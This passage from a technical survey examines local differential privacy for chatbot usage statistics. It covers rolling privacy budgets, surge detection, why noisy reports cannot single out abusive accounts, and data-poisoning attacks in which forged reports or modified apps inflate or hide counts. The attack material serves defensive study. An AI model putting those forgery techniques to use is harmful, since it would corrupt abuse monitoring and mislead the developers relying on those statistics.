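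A device meets this definition if it uses independent noise each day and its daily budgets ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ and so on add up to at most ε over any w consecutive days. Because the noise is independent, the probability of a sequence of reports is the product of the daily probabilities. When we take the ratio of these products for V and V′, the days on which V and V′ agree cancel. The days on which they differ all fall in one window, and each contributes a factor of at most e raised to that day's budget, so the ratio is at most e^ε. Budget becomes available again as old days leave the window, so reporting can continue indefinitely without increasing the noise.

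### Spending a monthly budget

The rule does not specify how to allocate ε within the window. The uniform method gives each day ε/w. Sampling uses the whole ε on one day in every w and repeats that day's result until the next collection.

With ten million users, a 30-day window, ε = 1 and a yes-or-no question, the uniform method gives each daily report an ε of 1/30, and the estimated share has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, or about 95,000 accounts. A central server that split its budget the same way would have a standard error of about 42 accounts. Sampling reduces the local standard error to 0.03 percentage points, but only on the day of collection, and the published figure is 29 days old by the end of the window.

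Ren and colleagues also adapted two methods from Kellaris and colleagues that publish a new figure only when the old one seems out of date. A central server can check this by comparing today's true counts with the last published figures, but a local collector has no true counts and must use half of the budget to detect change. Every device sends a daily report with a budget of ε/(2w), which the collector uses to estimate today's shares.

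The collector then squares the difference between each category's estimated share and its last published value, and averages the squares. Noise inflates this average by a known amount, which the collector subtracts to get an unbiased estimate of the true squared change. It compares this estimate with the publication error, the variance a new estimate would have at the publication budget currently available. If the change is larger, the devices send a second report with that budget and the collector publishes a new figure. Otherwise the collector repeats the old figure and saves the budget.

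The two methods differ in how they divide the other ε/2. Budget distribution gives each new publication half of the budget remaining in the window, so the first gets ε/4, the second ε/8 and the third ε/16. Kellaris and colleagues work through a three-day window with publications on days 1, 3 and 4. Day 1 gets ε/4 and day 3 gets ε/8. By day 4, day 1 has left the window and its budget is available again, so day 4 gets 3ε/16, more than day 3 did.

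Budget absorption gives each day an equal allowance of ε/(2w) and lets the collector add unused allowances from earlier days when it publishes a new figure. If a publication uses ten days' allowances, including its own, the collector has to repeat the published figure for the next nine days. Without this pause, a 30-day window starting on the publication day would contain 39 daily allowances instead of 30.

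With the same ten million users, both methods have trouble detecting change. The daily check has an ε of only 1/60, so its standard error is 1.9 points, twice that of the uniform method. It can easily miss a real change of one point. On a day when nothing has changed, noise alone would trigger a publication nearly a third of the time at first. With budget distribution, the first publication in a window has a standard error of 0.13 points, and the error doubles with each later one. The fourth is slightly less accurate than a daily estimate under the uniform method, and the fifth has an error of about 2 points. Accuracy declines more slowly with budget absorption. By Ren and colleagues' approximation, five evenly spaced publications would each have an error of about 0.54 points.

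This helps explain why Schäler, Hütter and Schäler (2023) found, in *Benchmarking the Utility of w-event Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, that one of two simple baselines could be expected to give good or even the best accuracy.

### Splitting the users instead

Dividing users among days generally gives better estimates than dividing ε among days, as it does with questions. In the population method, the collector assigns the ten million users to 30 groups of about 333,000. One group reports each day, in a fixed rotation, with the full ε of 1. No user reports more than once in any 30 consecutive days, so the method satisfies the same w-event guarantee as the uniform split.

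Splitting the users reduces the daily standard error from 0.95 to 0.17 points and cuts the number of reports sent to a thirtieth. Ren and colleagues proved that splitting the users always gives the smaller error, whether the devices use k-ary randomized response or optimized unary encoding.

| Method (ε = 1, 30 days, ten million users) | Who reports | ε per report | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
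| Uniform budget split | Everyone, every day | 1/30 | 0.95 points |
| Sampling | Everyone, one day in 30 | 1 | 0.03 points on that day |
| Population split | One user in 30, every day | 1 | 0.17 points |
| Daily change check, splitting the budget | Everyone, every day | 1/60 | 1.90 points |
| Daily change check, splitting the users | One user in 60, every day | 1 | 0.24 points |

The adaptive methods improve too. Half of the users are available for change checks and the other half for publications, and everyone who reports uses the full ε. The check becomes eight times as precise. False triggers are about as common as before, but they reduce accuracy less, because halving the number of users multiplies the error by only 1.4. The fifth publication in a window has an error of about 0.24 points, compared with 2 points when the method splits the budget.

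Splitting the users adds a small sampling error, since each day's figure comes from a different thirtieth of them. For a use with a 1% share, the error is about 0.02 points, negligible next to the noise. Missing reports could be a bigger problem. Ren and colleagues designed the method for devices that report reliably, and they warn that users who join and leave at random would complicate it. People who don't open a chatbot on their assigned day may also differ from those who do.

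### Spotting a surge

*MTSP-LDP* (Liu and Zhao, 2025) defines surge monitoring as a comparison between two consecutive periods. The collector estimates the count for a value in each period and raises an alarm if the increase exceeds a threshold. The comparison uses only reports the collector already has, so by the post-processing property it causes no additional privacy loss.

Both estimates contain noise, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of one estimate. In the running example, the difference between two days has a standard error of 1.34 points with the uniform budget split and 0.24 points with the population split. Suppose the developer will accept about one false alarm a year and wants to catch a real surge 95% of the time. The share of users with a given use would have to rise overnight by about 5.9 points under the budget split, or about 1.04 points under the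 population split. If 1% of users ask the chatbot to write phishing emails, the developer could reliably detect a jump to just over 2% with the population split, but would need a jump to nearly 7% with the budget split.

Averaging over a longer period makes smaller surges detectable. With the population split, the developer can compare each week's average with the previous week's, again accepting about one false alarm a year. This would reliably detect a rise of about 0.33 percentage points, or 33,000 accounts. A new scam that spreads to 1,000 accounts would add 0.01 points, far too little to detect reliably.

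These figures are for a single yes-or-no question. If devices use optimized unary encoding to report from a long list of topics, the standard errors double, and the thresholds again have to be stricter.

Sampling gives accurate figures but is badly suited to this task, because a surge that starts the day after a collection goes undetected for four weeks. In tests by Ren and colleagues, it generally performed worst at detecting when a statistic had crossed a threshold.

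Memoized reports would show a surge much more clearly. An account whose true answer stays the same sends the same bit on both days, so its noise cancels when the collector compares the totals. If 100,000 accounts switch from no to yes at ε = ln 3 and no others change, the estimated rise has a standard error of only about 390 accounts. But the repetition that makes the estimate precise also weakens privacy, because the collector can see which accounts' reports changed.

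### Later refinements

Liu and Zhao's local method gives more of the privacy budget to days when the data is changing, and lets the collector answer several kinds of question from the same reports. Each value is a leaf of a binary tree whose higher nodes cover wider ranges, and the collector assigns different users to report at different levels. To count the people who sent between zero and six messages, the collector can add three estimates, for 0–3, 4–5 and 6, instead of seven. A developer could therefore ask about one value, a range or a sudden increase without using more of the budget.

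*Dual Utilization of Perturbation for Stream Data Publication under Local Differential Privacy* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that relies on the device knowing both the true value and the noisy one it sent. In the paper's example, on a scale from 0 to 1, the first true value is 0.01 and the device happens to report 0. It adds the missing 0.01 to the next value, 0.15, and randomizes 0.16 instead. Errors in one direction then tend to offset errors in the other, which makes averages over several days more accurate. The paper proves that the method satisfies w-event privacy. A separate proof is needed because the rule about adding up daily budgets assumes that each report depends only on that day's value, and here a later report also depends on earlier ones.

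Other recent work lets users choose their own protection. *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy* (Du, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives each user a separate window and budget in the central model. *Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this to users who change their settings over time. This second method is also central, and the server must ensure that each new release fits both the budget a user has already used and the protection the user has requested for the days ahead.

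*PLDP-IDS* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) brought personal windows and budgets to the local model. In its example, 9,800 of 10,000 drivers want protection over four time steps and 200 want it over eight. The standard error of an estimated share is 15.3 percentage points if everyone has to use the longer window, but 7.5 points if each group uses its own. Each device also records its reports and refuses any request that would exceed its budget for the window, so a dishonest server can make the statistics worse by requesting reports at the wrong times but cannot make a device exceed the limit its owner set.

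When users choose their own privacy settings, those with more sensitive data tend to choose stronger protection, so the groups differ in what they ask a chatbot about as well as in how noisy their reports are. Filling in the noisier group's figures from the other group's would therefore bias the result, and *PLDP-IDS* includes a method for estimating how much to use the other group's data. The method also treats each user's settings as public, so the privacy guarantee does not cover what someone reveals by picking the strictest setting because of what they discuss with a chatbot.

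### Behavior that outlasts the window

w-event privacy limits the loss in each window, but a user's losses in separate windows add up. Behavior that lasts for k separate windows can lose up to kε. To see why, start with a history that contains the behavior and replace it with something innocuous one window at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of the reports by a factor of at most e^ε, so k replacements change it by at most e^(kε).

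With a 30-day window and ε = 1, someone who asks about the same illness for 360 days can have a total privacy loss of up to 12. The probabilities of the same reports with and without the illness can then differ by a factor of up to about 163,000. Losses also add up when the questions are intermittent. A few days of questions in January and a few more in June fall in separate windows, so their combined privacy loss can reach 2ε.

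A longer window covers more of such a history but increases the noise. If the population method used a 360-day window, each daily group would have about 28,000 of the ten million users, and the daily standard error would rise from 0.17 to 0.58 points.

Feng, Mohammady and colleagues (2023), in *DPI*, try to limit the privacy loss over a user's whole history even when the stream never ends. They set the budgets for successive steps using an infinite series of decreasing amounts with a finite sum. However, their method uses the central model of differential privacy, and they note that a very long and changeable stream may need a restart to refresh the budget. For users who remain in the data, the new budget then adds to their earlier privacy loss.

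## Theory: why the reports cannot single out an abusive account

The definition of LDP limits how well anyone can use the reports to tell abusive accounts from innocent ones. This limit applies to a developer that has found fraud in its statistics and wants to identify the accounts behind it. When the abuse is rare, the reports are almost useless for this purpose.

### Flagging as a statistical test

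A flagging rule determines from an account's report whether to flag the account. Its true-positive rate, T, is the share of abusive accounts it flags, and its false-positive rate, F, is the share of innocent accounts it flags. The developer wants a high T and a very low F.

Let S be the set of reports that lead to a flag. T is then the probability that an abusive account sends a report in S, and F is the probability that an innocent account does. Under LDP, each report in S is at most e^ε times as likely to come from an abusive account as from an innocent one. Adding up the probabilities over all the reports in S gives the same limit for the whole set:

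T ≤ e^ε · F.

The same argument applied to the reports that do not lead to a flag gives a second limit, 1 − F ≤ e^ε(1 − T), which matters mainly when ε is large. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, credit these limits to Wasserman and Zhou. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that a procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if and only if every possible test obeys both limits. Therefore, no design can keep the guarantee and also allow a test that exceeds them.

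At ε = 1, a rule that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts can catch at most 0.27% of abusive ones.

| ε | Most abusive accounts it can catch, flagging 0.1% of innocent ones | Most it can catch, flagging 1% of innocent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.30% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Kifer and colleagues caution that these maximums assume a system that uses all of ε to reveal one fact about one person. Most central systems spread ε over many statistics, so they usually reveal less. But a yes-or-no question about abuse uses all of ε on one fact, and randomized response reaches the maximum exactly. At ε = 1, about 27% of innocent accounts send a yes. To flag only 0.1% of innocent accounts, the developer would have to flag only about one in 269 yes reports, chosen at random.

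Post-processing immunity means that no classifier applied to the reports can beat this limit, whether it is a simple rule or a language model. Reading everyone else's reports does not help either. Kifer and colleagues show that the limit holds for any distribution of other people's records, as long as that distribution does not depend on the fact in question.

That condition can fail when one person runs several accounts. If a developer knows from payment records that 20 accounts belong to the same person, all 20 reports are evidence about that person, and the total privacy loss can reach 20ε. This also affects innocent people. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that someone who uses several accounts or devices may reveal more than they expect.

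Outsiders can also use the limit to check a privacy claim. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes privacy auditing, in which an auditor runs a system on known inputs, estimates how often it produces certain outputs, and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the results. If a company's flagging rule catches 90% of abusive test accounts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, the ratio of the two rates is 90, so ε must be at least ln 90, or about 4.5. If the company claims that ε is 1, either the rule uses other data or the claim is wrong.

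### Most flagged accounts would be innocent

The problem is much worse when the base rate, the share of accounts that are abusive, is low. In the running example, 10,000 of the 100 million accounts commit fraud, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000. Suppose for now that the classifier on each device is always right and that each device answers once at ε = ln 3.

If the developer flags every account whose report is "yes", it catches 7,500 of the 10,000 fraudsters and misses the 2,500 whose reports are "no". It also flags a quarter of the 99,990,000 innocent accounts, or about 25 million. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is 0.03%.

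A review team could not fix this rule by checking a sample of flagged accounts. Among 1,000 of them, it would expect to find 0.3 fraudsters, compared with 0.1 among 1,000 accounts picked at random from the whole service. With LDP, the team may also have no stored conversations to read.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why the result is so poor. For a base rate f, the odds that a flagged account is abusive are

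f/(1 − f) × T/F,

and T/F cannot exceed e^ε. At ε = ln 3, a yes turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into 3 to 9,999.

Someone who wants to guess right as often as possible would do best to ignore the reports. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) shows that the best strategy for guessing the truth behind a randomized response is to go by the report if it is consistent with prior knowledge, and otherwise to go by the prior knowledge. Here, the prior odds of innocence are too strong for one yes to overturn. Guessing that all 100 million accounts are innocent produces 10,000 errors, compared with 25 million from believing every report.

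The same reports can still be good enough for counting. If 100,000 accounts were committing fraud, the estimate would usually fall within about 17,000 of the true number, far above zero. But 99.7% of the yeses would still come from innocent accounts. The developer can subtract the expected number of false yeses from the total without knowing which yeses are false.

### How large ε would have to be

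Flagging works if ε is large enough. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, proved that ε-differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on how certain an observer can become. Their observer knows every other record in a database and wants to know whether one person is in it, but the algebra is the same for a report about whether an account is abusive. To reach precision r at a base rate f, the system needs

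ε ≥ ln[ r(1 − f) / ((1 − r)f) ].

If 1 account in 10,000 commits fraud, a precision of 50% requires an ε of at least 9.2, and a precision of 99% requires at least 13.8. The required ε falls only slightly when abuse is more common.

| Base rate | ε for 50% precision | ε for 90% precision | ε for 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
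| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 |

Flagging fraudsters at 50% precision requires the odds to increase by a factor of 9,999. Agencies that choose ε by its effect on an adversary's odds allow much smaller increases. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) gives the example of an agency that tolerates at most a tenfold increase in an adversary's odds ratio, and only if that ratio starts very low.

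At ε = 9.2, only one yes-or-no report in 10,000 is false. At ε = 13.8, about 100 of the 100 million reports are false. At these settings, an ordinary user could hardly deny that a reported yes to any question was true.

Ordinary users also lose their protection sooner than fraudsters do, because private traits are often more common than abuse. Suppose the developer asks a second question, about an illness that 1% of users have. At ε = 4.6, half of the users who answer yes have the illness, while only about 1% of those who answer yes to the fraud question are fraudsters. At ε = 9.2, half of the yes answers to the fraud question are correct, compared with 99% of the yes answers to the illness question.

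A developer could use a large ε for the abuse question and a small one for everything else. Few innocent users would mind this if the classifier were perfect, because their reports would only reveal their innocence. But with almost no noise, reports from the imperfect classifier described earlier would flag about 9,000 fraudsters and a million innocent people, a precision of 0.9%, and those innocent people could no longer attribute their reports to noise. The ε values in the table are therefore minimums, because they assume a perfect classifier.

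### Targeting one browser

Erlingsson and colleagues studied the same problem as a privacy threat when they designed Chrome's system. They asked whether an attacker could use the reports to tell if a particular browser had a specific rare value, such as an unusual home page.

In their system, a report is a row of bits. In the version they analyzed, two hash functions assign each home page to two positions in the row. The device sets the two bits for its browser's home page to 1 and leaves the others at 0. It randomizes the row once, stores the result, and adds fresh noise to the stored row for each report. The best evidence that a browser has a given home page is a report in which both of that page's bits are 1.

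An attacker looking for browsers with a particular value would naturally collect every report with both bits set. Erlingsson and colleagues calculated the false discovery rate, which is the share of browsers in this group that do not have the value (1 minus the precision). If fewer than 10% of browsers have the value, a report with both bits set is still much more likely to come from a browser that does not have it. The researchers hope this will deter attackers.

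The published settings for Chrome's home-page collection show how weak the evidence is. One report with both bits set multiplies the odds by about 1.2, so the probability of a home page used by 1 in 1,000 browsers rises to about 1.2 in 1,000. An attacker who collects reports from the same browser indefinitely can average away the fresh noise and recover the stored row. If both bits are set there, they multiply the odds by about 2.8, which is still far too little to identify the home page. On about 14% of browsers with that home page, the first round of noise turns both bits to 0 in the stored row, so further reports never reveal them.

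The analysis also applies to the hijacked browsers that the system was meant to count. Google could learn from the reports how common a malicious home page was, but not which users to warn.

### Waiting for more reports

Even if each report is weak evidence, the developer could link reports by account and collect them over time. Under w-event privacy, each new window has its own privacy budget ε, so evidence about lasting behavior builds up.

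Suppose each account answers the fraud question once per 30-day window with ε = 1 and fresh noise. Each yes multiplies the odds that the account is abusive by e, and each no divides them by e. To reach 50% precision, the odds must rise by a factor of 9,999, whose natural logarithm is 9.2. Each report adds at most 1 to the natural logarithm of the odds, so the developer needs at least ten windows.

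It usually takes about twice as many windows, because abusive accounts' devices also send false answers. At ε = 1, an abusive account's device sends yes 73% of the time, which adds an average of 0.46 to the total per window. The average total reaches 9.2 after about 20 windows, or roughly 20 months.

After ten windows, the developer can flag only the accounts that reported yes every time, which would include about 440 of the 10,000 fraudsters and about 200 innocent accounts. After 20 windows, it can flag every account with at least 15 yes reports. This catches about 5,400 fraudsters and about 1,000 innocent accounts, a precision of 84%.

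The rule works by then because the privacy guarantee has become very weak. The total privacy loss over the 20 windows can be as high as 20. Kairouz and colleagues calculated exactly how much a series of reports can weaken the guarantee, even when an adversary chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. They also described a mechanism that reaches this limit, so no general theorem can prove that evidence always accumulates more slowly.

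Evidence accumulates just as quickly for any other lasting behavior. If the developer also asks about the illness that 1% of users have, at ε = 1 per window, it needs as few as five windows, and about ten on average, to reach 50% precision. After 20 windows, the rule of 15 yeses would identify people with the illness with 99.8% precision.

*Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack against a method that Apple uses. The attacker collects many noisy reports from one user and sorts the possible answers into groups, called pools, such as emojis by skin tone or news websites by political orientation. The attacker then uses a statistical model to estimate which pool the user chooses from most often, without trying to recover any single answer.

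With enough reports and Apple's own large values of ε, the attack did much better than random guessing. It worked best on people who often used emojis or visited sites from the groups in question and strongly preferred one group. It also estimated how likely each guess was to be correct, so an attacker could focus on the most exposed users.

Apple says it removes user identifiers after the reports reach its server, which would prevent anyone from linking the reports. Imperial College London's *Privacy gaps in Apple’s data collection scheme revealed* objects that users have to trust Apple to do this, when LDP is meant to make such trust unnecessary. A developer that wants to flag accounts cannot offer even this safeguard, because it has to keep the reports linked.

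Fraudsters can also avoid the accumulation of evidence more easily than ordinary users. They can open a new account every month, leaving one report per account, so the developer has to start again each time unless other data links the accounts. If they control the device, they can also alter the app to always report "no". A person with a chronic illness who keeps the same account for years has no reason to do either. Over time, linked reports may therefore expose honest, long-term users more reliably than careful fraudsters.

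Memoization would prevent most of this buildup, but then the developer cannot identify the fraudster either, however long it waits.

### Less noise for abusive accounts

The definition of local differential privacy rules out having the device add less noise when the true answer is "abusive" so that only abusers lose their privacy. As Microsoft Research states it, the inequality must hold for any pair of true values, including "innocent" and "abusive". The choice of noise level is part of the randomizing procedure, and the definition covers the whole procedure.

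Suppose innocent accounts keep the usual noise at ε = ln 3 and report yes a quarter of the time, while abusive accounts always report yes. The developer now catches all 10,000 abusive accounts but still flags 25 million innocent ones, so precision rises only from 0.03% to 0.04%.

The procedure also loses its privacy guarantee. Only an innocent account can now report "no", so a "no" proves innocence and the procedure has no finite ε, just like the one-coin survey.

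To reach 50% precision while catching every fraudster, the developer would have to reduce false yeses to about one innocent account in 10,000. That would mean removing noise from innocent users' answers, but the false yeses this noise produces are what make anyone else's yes deniable. Privacy definitions that deliberately exempt some people from protection avoid this conflict, but they offer a different guarantee.

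A common relaxation of differential privacy provides another possible loophole. It adds a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side of the definition, so the first limit on flagging becomes

T ≤ e^ε · F + δ.

A device could satisfy this version by revealing the true answer with probability δ and nothing otherwise. Assuming a perfect classifier, every account flagged this way would be abusive, but very few would be flagged. Kifer and colleagues note the common advice to keep δ much smaller than 1/n for n people. With 100 million accounts, even δ = 1/n would expose, on average, only 0.0001 fraudsters out of 10,000. Catching half of them would require δ = 0.5, so half of all users would send their true answers.

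### Combining the reports with other evidence

Developers have other evidence about accounts, including payment disputes, complaints from victims and sign-up patterns. They can combine this evidence with LDP reports, but most of the case against an account has to come from the other evidence.

If a complaint makes the developer 50% sure that an account is abusive, a yes at ε = ln 3 raises this to 75%, and a no lowers it to 25%. Kazan and colleagues calculated the largest possible change in percentage points. At ε = ln 3 it is about 27 points, which occurs when a yes raises the developer's belief from 36.6% to 63.4%. When the developer knows only the base rate, the change is 0.02 points.

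A report can therefore help a developer decide which of two complaints to investigate first, but it also exposes innocent people to the same kind of inference. For example, someone who already half suspects that a user is ill can learn much more from a noisy answer than someone with no suspicion.

The statistics can also give the developer reason to suspect accounts without relying on their individual reports. Suppose 20,000 customers signed up through one reseller, and 6,000 of them commit fraud. If the developer attaches the reseller's name, without noise, to each report, it can estimate the number of fraudsters among them with a standard error of about 120. It then knows that about 30% of the reseller's customers are fraudsters, and it can check those customers' accounts more closely or stop accepting sign-ups from that reseller.

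Any one customer's report barely affects that figure, and the developer would suspect a customer of that reseller even if their device had never reported. Like Dwork and Roth, Kifer and colleagues do not count such conclusions as breaches of privacy. But a developer that suspended the whole group would punish 14,000 innocent customers.

These limits don't apply to records that the developer keeps outside the LDP system. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can classify each prompt as it arrives and store the result under the account's name. The accuracy of its flags would then be limited only by the classifier and the base rate. Real enforcement relies on such records, and LDP doesn't protect users from anyone who obtains them.

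## Experiments: accuracy and false reports in simulation

In a simulation, the researcher starts with everyone's true answer, adds the noise in software and measures how far the estimate is from the truth. A collector in the field cannot measure this error because it does not have the true answers. Researchers have used simulations to compare methods for repeated daily reporting and to test what happens when some reports are forged.

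### Splitting the budget or splitting the users

Ren and colleagues ran seven methods on six streams, three invented and three recorded.

| Stream | Users | Possible answers | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three synthetic streams | 200,000 each | 2 | 800 |
| Beijing taxis, by area | 10,357 | 5 | 886 |
| Foursquare check-ins, by country | 265,149 | 77 | 447 |
| Taobao ad clicks, by product category | 1,023,154 | 117 | 432 |

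In the synthetic streams, the true share of yes answers followed a random walk, a sine wave or a curve that rose and levelled off. The experiments measured error as the average gap between the estimate and the true value, as a proportion of the true value. The methods that split the users had far smaller errors than those that split ε.

With ε = 1 and a window of 20 steps, the variance formula gives a standard error of 4.5 percentage points on the synthetic streams for splitting the budget evenly, and about 1 point for splitting the population. On the taxi data, which has few users, the errors are about 39 and 6 points. The average area holds 20% of the taxis, so an error of 39 points makes the budget split useless there.

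No method had the smallest error on every stream. Sampling, which surveys everyone once per window and repeats the result, had the smallest error when the random walk typically moved by 0.1 or 0.2 points per step. When the steps were larger, sampling was less accurate than the adaptive methods, which publish a new figure only when the old one seems out of date. On the streams with the largest steps, a plain rotation of users did slightly better than the adaptive methods. A developer would therefore need some idea of how quickly a statistic changes before choosing how to collect it.

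Ren and colleagues also tested whether the methods could detect a statistic crossing a threshold, with ε = 1 and a window of 50 steps. They set the threshold three-quarters of the way from a stream's lowest value to its highest. For the sine wave, which runs from 2.5% to 12.5%, the threshold was 10%. An even budget split would have a standard error of about 11 points here, which is more than the wave's range, while a population split would have one of about 1.5 points.

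In the tests, the population methods generally detected crossings better than budget absorption, and the adaptive population methods usually did best. Sampling generally did worst. On the sine wave, its noise is only about 0.2 points, but the true share can move by 2.4 points before the next collection.

Splitting the users also reduced traffic. With a 20-step window and ε = 1, devices sent about 1.27 reports per step under budget distribution, but about one every 25 steps under the population version of absorption.

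### Gains from newer stream methods

In *PLDP-IDS*, Du and colleagues let users choose their own windows and privacy budgets. They ran tests on two recorded streams, one from 10,269 taxis and one from 13,216 Foursquare users, and on three synthetic streams with 10,000 users each. Every stream had five possible answers. The strictest setting in each test had an ε between 0.5 and 2.5 and a window between 40 and 200 steps.

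Compared with a direct extension of Ren and colleagues' absorption method, their best method cut the average squared error by 52.3% on the recorded streams and 40.8% on the synthetic ones. The typical error fell by less, about 31% and 23%, because those figures are for squared errors. The improvement is useful but much smaller than the gain from splitting the users.

*Dual Utilization of Perturbation for Stream Data Publication under Local Differential Privacy* describes a method in which each device corrects its later reports for the noise in its earlier ones. In experiments by Du and colleagues, this method also beat existing local methods. One version then smooths the results with a moving average over the steps before and after each point. This reduces noise in a published trend but is awkward for live alarms, because the collector has to wait for the later steps and the average spreads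 out brief spikes.

### Why a forged report counts as more than one person

In these accuracy tests, every device is assumed to follow the instructions. But someone who controls a device can skip the randomizer and send any report, and the collector's correction for noise then magnifies the false report's effect on the estimate.

At ε = ln 3, the correction amounts to counting each yes as 1.5 people and each no as −0.5. An honest device whose true answer is yes reports yes 75% of the time, so on average it adds 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1 to the count. A device adds 1.5 if it always reports yes and subtracts 0.5 if it always reports no.

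A forger who always reports yes counts as e^ε/(e^ε − 1) people in the estimate. That is barely more than one at ε = 8, but 1.6 at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1, so stronger privacy gives each forger more influence.

Splitting the budget makes this worse. Suppose 1% of accounts always report yes, with a total ε of 1 over a 30-day window. If each daily report gets an ε of 1/30, each constant yes counts as about 30 people, and the forgers add about 30 percentage points to the estimate. With a population split, they add about 1.6 points, provided the collector assigns accounts to days at random to prevent an attacker from concentrating forgers on one day.

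Cheu, Smith and Ullman proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) that every local method without follow-up questions has this weakness. On a yes-or-no question, m dishonest users out of n can shift the estimated share by about m/(εn), ignoring constant factors. If they lied about their answers but let the software add its usual noise, they could shift it by only m/n.

The proof compares two situations. In one, half the population has the trait and an attacker has forged some of the reports. In the other, everyone is honest and more than half have the trait. The attacker can make the reports in the first situation look like those in the second, so the collector cannot tell from the reports alone which situation is real.

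Estimates over long lists of categories are even more vulnerable to dishonest users. Cheu and colleagues define the breakdown point as the largest share of dishonest users that any method can tolerate while still giving meaningful accuracy. For estimating a whole distribution over d categories, it is roughly ε/√d. Ignoring constant factors, the breakdown point for 100 topics is 10% of users at ε = 1 and 1% at ε = 0.1.

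### What 5% of fake users can do

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) measured attacks that inflate the estimated counts of chosen answers. One test used US census records that placed 389,894 people in 102 cities. The researchers added enough fake users to make up 5% of the total, set ε to 1 and targeted ten randomly chosen cities.

With optimized unary encoding, a report has one bit per city. Each fake user sets all ten target bits to 1, along with 17 other bits chosen at random, because an honest report would contain about 27 ones and a report with fewer would look suspicious. Each target bit adds about 3.2 people to its city's estimated count, so one fake user adds about 32 people across the ten cities.

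If the fake users had lied about living in those cities but randomized their answers as instructed, they would have added at most 5 percentage points to the cities' combined share. Their forged reports added 158 points. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, with and without two defenses.

| Method | No defense | Estimates adjusted to sum to 100% | Suspected fake users removed | Both defenses |
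|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-ary randomized response | 272 | 43 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Optimized unary encoding | 158 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Local hashing | 118 | 43 | 118 | 43 |

Forcing the estimates to be non-negative and sum to 100% removes the impossible totals, but the ten cities still gain more than 40 points. It also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it cannot protect a list of the most common items. On all three of the study's datasets, the largest with a million users, making 5% of users fake was enough to push ten random items into the top 15. If a developer collects the most common jailbreak prompts this way, an attacker could fill the list with prompts of their choosing.

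### Detecting the forgers

Cao and colleagues' other defense looks for groups of items that appear together in too many reports. It detected nearly all the fake users under unary encoding in the census test, but failed when fake users made up 0.1% of the total or less, or when they promoted only one or two items. An attacker could also evade it by having each fake user promote a random subset of the targets. The defense cannot work with k-ary randomized response, because each report contains only one item.

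Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, built a better detector of fake users. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged users who are fake with the share of fake users it flags, was about 0.8 in most tests of the standard attack, compared with about 0.3 for the earlier defense. They also devised a stealthier attack that varies the number of ones from report to report, as real noise would. Against that attack, they instead use a test that detects whether an attack is under way but does not identify the fake users. The test was right every time in almost all the settings they tried.

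These detectors are consistent with the limits on flagging abusive accounts, which apply to devices that run the randomizer. The detectors can identify a forged report when the randomizer would be unlikely to produce it. Li and colleagues note that someone who runs the randomizer on a false answer looks just like an honest user.

With local hashing, the collector can limit what an attacker can do by assigning each device's hash function, instead of letting the device choose one that maps several target items to the same value. Publishing results, however, helps attackers. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) assumes that attackers can use past statistics to estimate how common each item is, which helps them decide which rankings to attack. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* (2025) extends such attacks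 to questions about ranges of values.

### Misuse statistics when abusers control the app

Most of these experiments study attackers who want to inflate a number, but fraudsters usually want to reduce one. The same correction for noise helps them do this.

Suppose that 100,000 of a developer's 100 million accounts commit fraud and that each device answers once at ε = ln 3. The number of fraudulent accounts is well above the detection floor of 28,500. If two-thirds of the fraudsters install a modified app that always reports no, they subtract about 33,000 from the estimate. This cancels the contribution of the remaining third, so the estimate averages zero. Without the noise, the count would still include those accounts.

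If all 100,000 users ran the modified app, the estimate would average −50,000, nearly six standard errors below zero, so the developer would know that something was wrong but not who was responsible.

An attacker can also create a false alarm: even if nobody commits fraud, about 9,500 fake accounts that always report yes would raise the expected estimate to the alarm threshold of 14,200. Cao and colleagues cite underground prices, now at least seven years old, of 3 to 50 cents for a phone-verified Google account. At those prices, the fake accounts would cost about $285 to $4,750. A competitor might pay that to make a developer restrict a useful feature.

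Cheu and colleagues recommend software attestation, in which a device proves that it is running unmodified code. They also point to shuffling and to cryptographic methods that compute totals jointly, which are more accurate and much harder to manipulate. A developer that runs the randomizer on its own servers or in an enclave can also prevent users from forging reports. Abusers can still create accounts and type misleading prompts, but each false answer then adds only one person to the estimated count on average.

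Running the randomizer on users' own devices therefore requires the least trust from users, but it also gives the developer the least reason to believe their reports.

### Randomizing the prompt itself

All of these methods reduce a conversation to a category or a number before adding noise. Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, tried randomizing the text instead, so that people could use a remote chatbot without revealing names, addresses and other identifying details.

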